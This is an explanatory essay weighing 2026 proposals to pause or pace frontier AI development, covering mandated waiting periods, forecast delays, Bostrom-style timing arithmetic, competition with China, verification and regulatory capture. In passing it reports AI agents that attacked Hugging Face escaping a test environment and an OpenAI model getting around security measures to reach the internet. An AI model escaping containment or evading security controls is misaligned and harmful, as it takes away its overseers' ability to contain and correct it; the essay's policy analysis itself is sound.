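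Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead wants a law that slows the most advanced companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further models, except for safety work. Development beyond certain levels of ability would have to stop until safety caught up, but Amodei doesn't specify those levels.

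Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their concern in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* differs from that of most writing on alignment. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

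| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if they refuse |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Advanced AI, large computing centres and research on algorithms | No fixed end | Nations, by treaty |
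| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for now other advanced development | Permanently for superintelligence; until safety rules exist for the rest | US government |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger new model to build others; models that outrun safety | 60 to 90 days, extendable; until safety catches up | US government |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past agreed levels of ability | Until the developer shows it has adequate safeguards | Standards agreed among companies |

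People now call the milder proposals "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers choosing how fast AI advances to halting and restarting it, but complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice.

OpenAI's proposal shows how hard it is to decide when a model has reached a limit. The company suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also wouldn't work for the JEPA machines LeCun wants to build, because they don't predict words.

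### How much time the new measures would buy

Anthropic has already adopted weaker versions of two of these ideas. For its next model, it delayed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January. It also waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on more capable successors.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these measures would delay automated AI research and later systems (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

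| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous abilities by only an estimated two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods during those six weeks and use them in the postponed training run.

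*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the project's latest forecasting model to superintelligence itself. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn. But each 60-day wait sets the company back by much less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

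Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 126-day delay is about a third of a year. Both estimates depend on the same model of AI progress, which did not predict METR's findings at Anthropic, so the exact figures could be well off. It is easier to trust the reason for the small effect, which is that a company that has to leave its newest model idle will use its second-newest.

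A short delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it well. Anthropic says it wants to improve the new model's alignment and make the model harder to steal. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to add more than 100. Six weeks might be long enough to close a known security hole, though probably not to solve scalable oversight.

### Why the date matters

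If superintelligence is decades away, a pause now is hard to justify because safety researchers would spend it studying systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. If LeCun is also right that language models can't become superintelligent, halting their development would delay useful products but not superintelligence.

Russell's alien-landing argument for early preparation is a good reason to fund safety research and start treaty talks, which may take years. It's a weaker reason to stop work on present systems, because people can prepare while development goes on.

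The timing of a pause matters more if superintelligence is a few years away. Bostrom argues that safety research will speed up once AGI can be built, because researchers will be able to test the system itself and get its help instead of guessing what it will be like. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

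This plan puts the delay where people would learn the most from it. But it depends on researchers being able to keep the finished system in a laboratory while they study it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a test environment. It also requires a company to stop when it has the most to gain by continuing. A company might not manage that if it had never practised a smaller halt, or had never faced a regulator able to order one.

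Support for a pause depends as much on beliefs about control as on beliefs about when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who thinks engineers will keep control without a pause will see mostly disadvantages in a delay. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy that nobody can ever control a superintelligence has no reason to end a pause. A temporary pause makes most sense to people who think the risk is serious now but that more research would reduce it.

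### When does a year's delay save lives?

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, delaying it would allow many deaths that it could have prevented. But delay might also reduce the chance that it kills everyone, so one can weigh the two effects against each other.

Suppose superintelligence ends all deaths on the day it arrives, unless it causes human extinction. Let x be the risk of extinction if a company launches it now, y the risk if the company waits a year, and d the share of people who die during that year. A person picked at random survives with probability 1 − x if the launch is now and (1 − d)(1 − y) if it is later. Waiting saves more of the people now alive when

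(1 − d)(1 − y) > 1 − x

or, rearranged,

x − y > d(1 − y)

If the risk of extinction is small, a year's delay is worthwhile once it cuts that risk by about 0.75 percentage points. The required cut falls to 0.68 points when the starting risk is 10%, and to 0.38 points when it is 50%, because an earlier launch would probably have killed many of the people who die during the delay.

By the same reckoning, Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.26 percentage points. Though that reduction seems small, 21 million people would die during the delay, and postponing the same launch without making it safer would save none of them.

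Bostrom uses a higher death rate of 2.5% a year, because he assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and a constant 1/40 chance of dying each year. For a delay of a year or two, 0.75% is the better figure, since it is the share of people who now die each year. Over a delay of several decades, the people now alive will grow old, so their yearly death rate will rise towards his figure and eventually past it.

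The best length of delay depends on how fast research reduces the risk. The table applies the rule above one year at a time until another year of delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

| Fall in risk each year | Starts at 10%, 0.75% die yearly | Starts at 10%, 2.5% die yearly | Starts at 50%, 0.75% die yearly | Starts at 50%, 2.5% die yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a hundredth | launch now | launch now | 15 years | launch now |
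| By a tenth | 4 years | launch now | 19 years | 9 years |
| By half | 3 years | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| By nine-tenths | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

Two people who both put the risk at 10%, and both expect research to cut it by a tenth each year, can still disagree about whether to wait four years or not at all if they use different death rates. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if research goes very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly moves.

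### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that superintelligence could prevent every death. If it could prevent only half of them, half as large a cut in risk would justify a year's delay. If ordinary medicine or present AI would save many of the same people, the necessary cut would be smaller still.

The calculation also compares survival rates, whereas Bostrom compares lengths of life. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because they would keep the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy if

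(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Average life expectancy breaks even at a 97% risk, but that doesn't mean anyone should accept that risk. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining years, and his later models allow for such caution. He also points out that an old or very ill person may gain from an early launch, while a healthy young person has more time to wait. The calculation treats all of them as one group and doesn't consider whether they consent.

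Critics dislike even the more cautious versions. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would use the paper's metaphors to justify acceleration, though the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's viewpoint as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more complex view. Olle Häggström finds the paper's conclusions abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

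### Counting people who don't exist yet

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people already alive. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to also analyse the view that counts future people, and that this would matter for an overall judgement.

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, while a year's delay would not. Suppose the future would otherwise hold 100 times as many people as are alive now. The loss from extinction would then be about 100 times as large, but the harm from the delay would stay the same, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least about 0.0074 percentage points. A longer future would make the required reduction even smaller. On this view, even a very long delay can be right if research keeps lowering the risk.

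Delaying superintelligence may not make future generations safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so waiting for it leaves them exposed for longer. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is the larger part of it, and to raise it otherwise. Nearly everyone who wants a pause because they fear superintelligence thinks AI is the larger part.

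### China and the length of the lead

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 126-day delay would use up about a third to two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down.

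Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research immediately to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

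thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America can afford to slow down more than Amodei does, and has a good question for him: would he support an indefinite pause if every country joined? If he would, his objection is really about enforcement. If he wouldn't, the argument about China isn't his main reason.

The argument also depends on whether the builders of the winning machine could control it. If they could, it would matter a great deal which country they worked for. If nobody could, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one, and winning would have no value. So people who cite China as a reason to hurry are also assuming that someone will solve the control problem in time.

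An agreement to pause development would be difficult to reach. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is worried about existential risk too. In his essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that Washington and Beijing have set up to report AI incidents as a first step, though it does not slow development.

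### Could anyone check?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the development of superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. One reason they gave was the falling cost of development.

Large training runs are easier to monitor than people's laptops because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Amodei supports a bill that would track Nvidia's AI chips more closely after their sale abroad. The bill is meant to keep the chips from China, but similar tracking could help inspectors check compliance with an agreement. Any limit on computing power would have to tighten over time. If better software halves the computing power needed for a given result every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, then a training run that needs 100,000 chips for some dangerous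 ability today would need about 16,000 in a year and 400 in three years. Restricting computing power would gradually become less effective unless the treaty also slowed research on algorithms, which is harder for inspectors to measure.

Outsiders can't easily verify a single company's promise either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. On 26 October, the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blogger does believe that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied and which work counts as safety research, exempt from the 14-day rule.

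Embedded evaluators could check such things if they had enough access. thezvi reports that the companies haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also fears that a company could meet a legal duty to write risk reports without making anything safer.

OpenAI complains that a laboratory that slows down can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. It has promised to publish its perplexity scores, but Diario TI reports that outsiders can't verify those either, because they come from the company's internal code.

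### Who benefits from the rules?

LeCun has long suspected that fear of AI serves the companies that spread it. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect the firms they are meant to restrain. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests, while smaller rivals and people who share free models may have to give up. He has also compared holding back AI now to banning jet engines in 1920.

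Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies "close the club" behind them. He added that Amodei said much about aligning AI but did not address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

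Some features of Amodei's plan don't fit this suspicion well. Small companies would be exempt. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. Firms that seek protection from regulators usually want the opposite of both. On the other hand, a small company that caught up with the leaders would have to meet all their obligations at once. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, also rose 15.9% on the day of its announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them at the close.

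Le Pogam's point about officials deserves a fuller answer than Amodei's outline gives. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but still trusts a government more than companies to weigh risks to the public against the companies' profits.

A pause could benefit the people proposing it and still be a good idea. Bengio and Russell had no large AI company to protect when they asked for one in 2023, and LeCun's firm has an interest in open models. LeCun's comparison with jets depends on timing. Banning jets in 1920 would have been foolish because they were years away and nobody knew what they would look like. His argument is weaker if the machines people want to regulate are close to those that companies are already training.

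### Computing power that piles up

A badly designed pause could lead to a larger jump in AI ability once it ends. If a law stopped big training runs for two years while companies kept buying chips and doubled their computing power each year, the first run after the pause could use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. Developers might then skip a level of ability that they would otherwise have tested and learned from. McAleese lists this surplus of hardware, which researchers call an overhang, among the ways delay could raise the risk from AI.

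Better methods can accumulate during a pause, just as chips can. A pause could limit the surplus by restricting chip purchases, or by letting training grow in small steps afterwards. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for bigger models, although they could still rent them out or use them to serve more customers. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow new methods as well as new models. Amodei prefers to block particular models that cross a threshold. His rule interferes less with harmless research but, unlike a cap on computing power, it works only if someone can measure the danger correctly.

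### What has actually slowed down

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one got around security measures and reached the internet, Business Standard reports. The company says the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. It released two models on 9 November, but has now put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports.

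Governments have mostly asked for information and testing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the dangers, while laws in California and New York make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws limits how fast models may improve. In September the White House and several AI companies agreed to an accord recommending measures similar to embedded evaluators. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made a stricter American law more likely. Members of Congress are also trying to attach three bills on chip exports to a defence bill that must pass by year's end. Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

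The public seems to favour caution. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its October 2025 statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. However, the institute campaigns for a ban, and people readily agree to a condition as reasonable as "proven safe". Respondents weren't asked what they would give up for that safety, such as a year's medical progress or a lead over China.

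Researchers were more divided in 2023, when AI Impacts asked them which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current pace. Cybernews' much smaller poll of October 2026 found a majority for slowing or stopping, but Cybernews asked different people a different question, so the two results can't show how far opinion has moved since the July attack.
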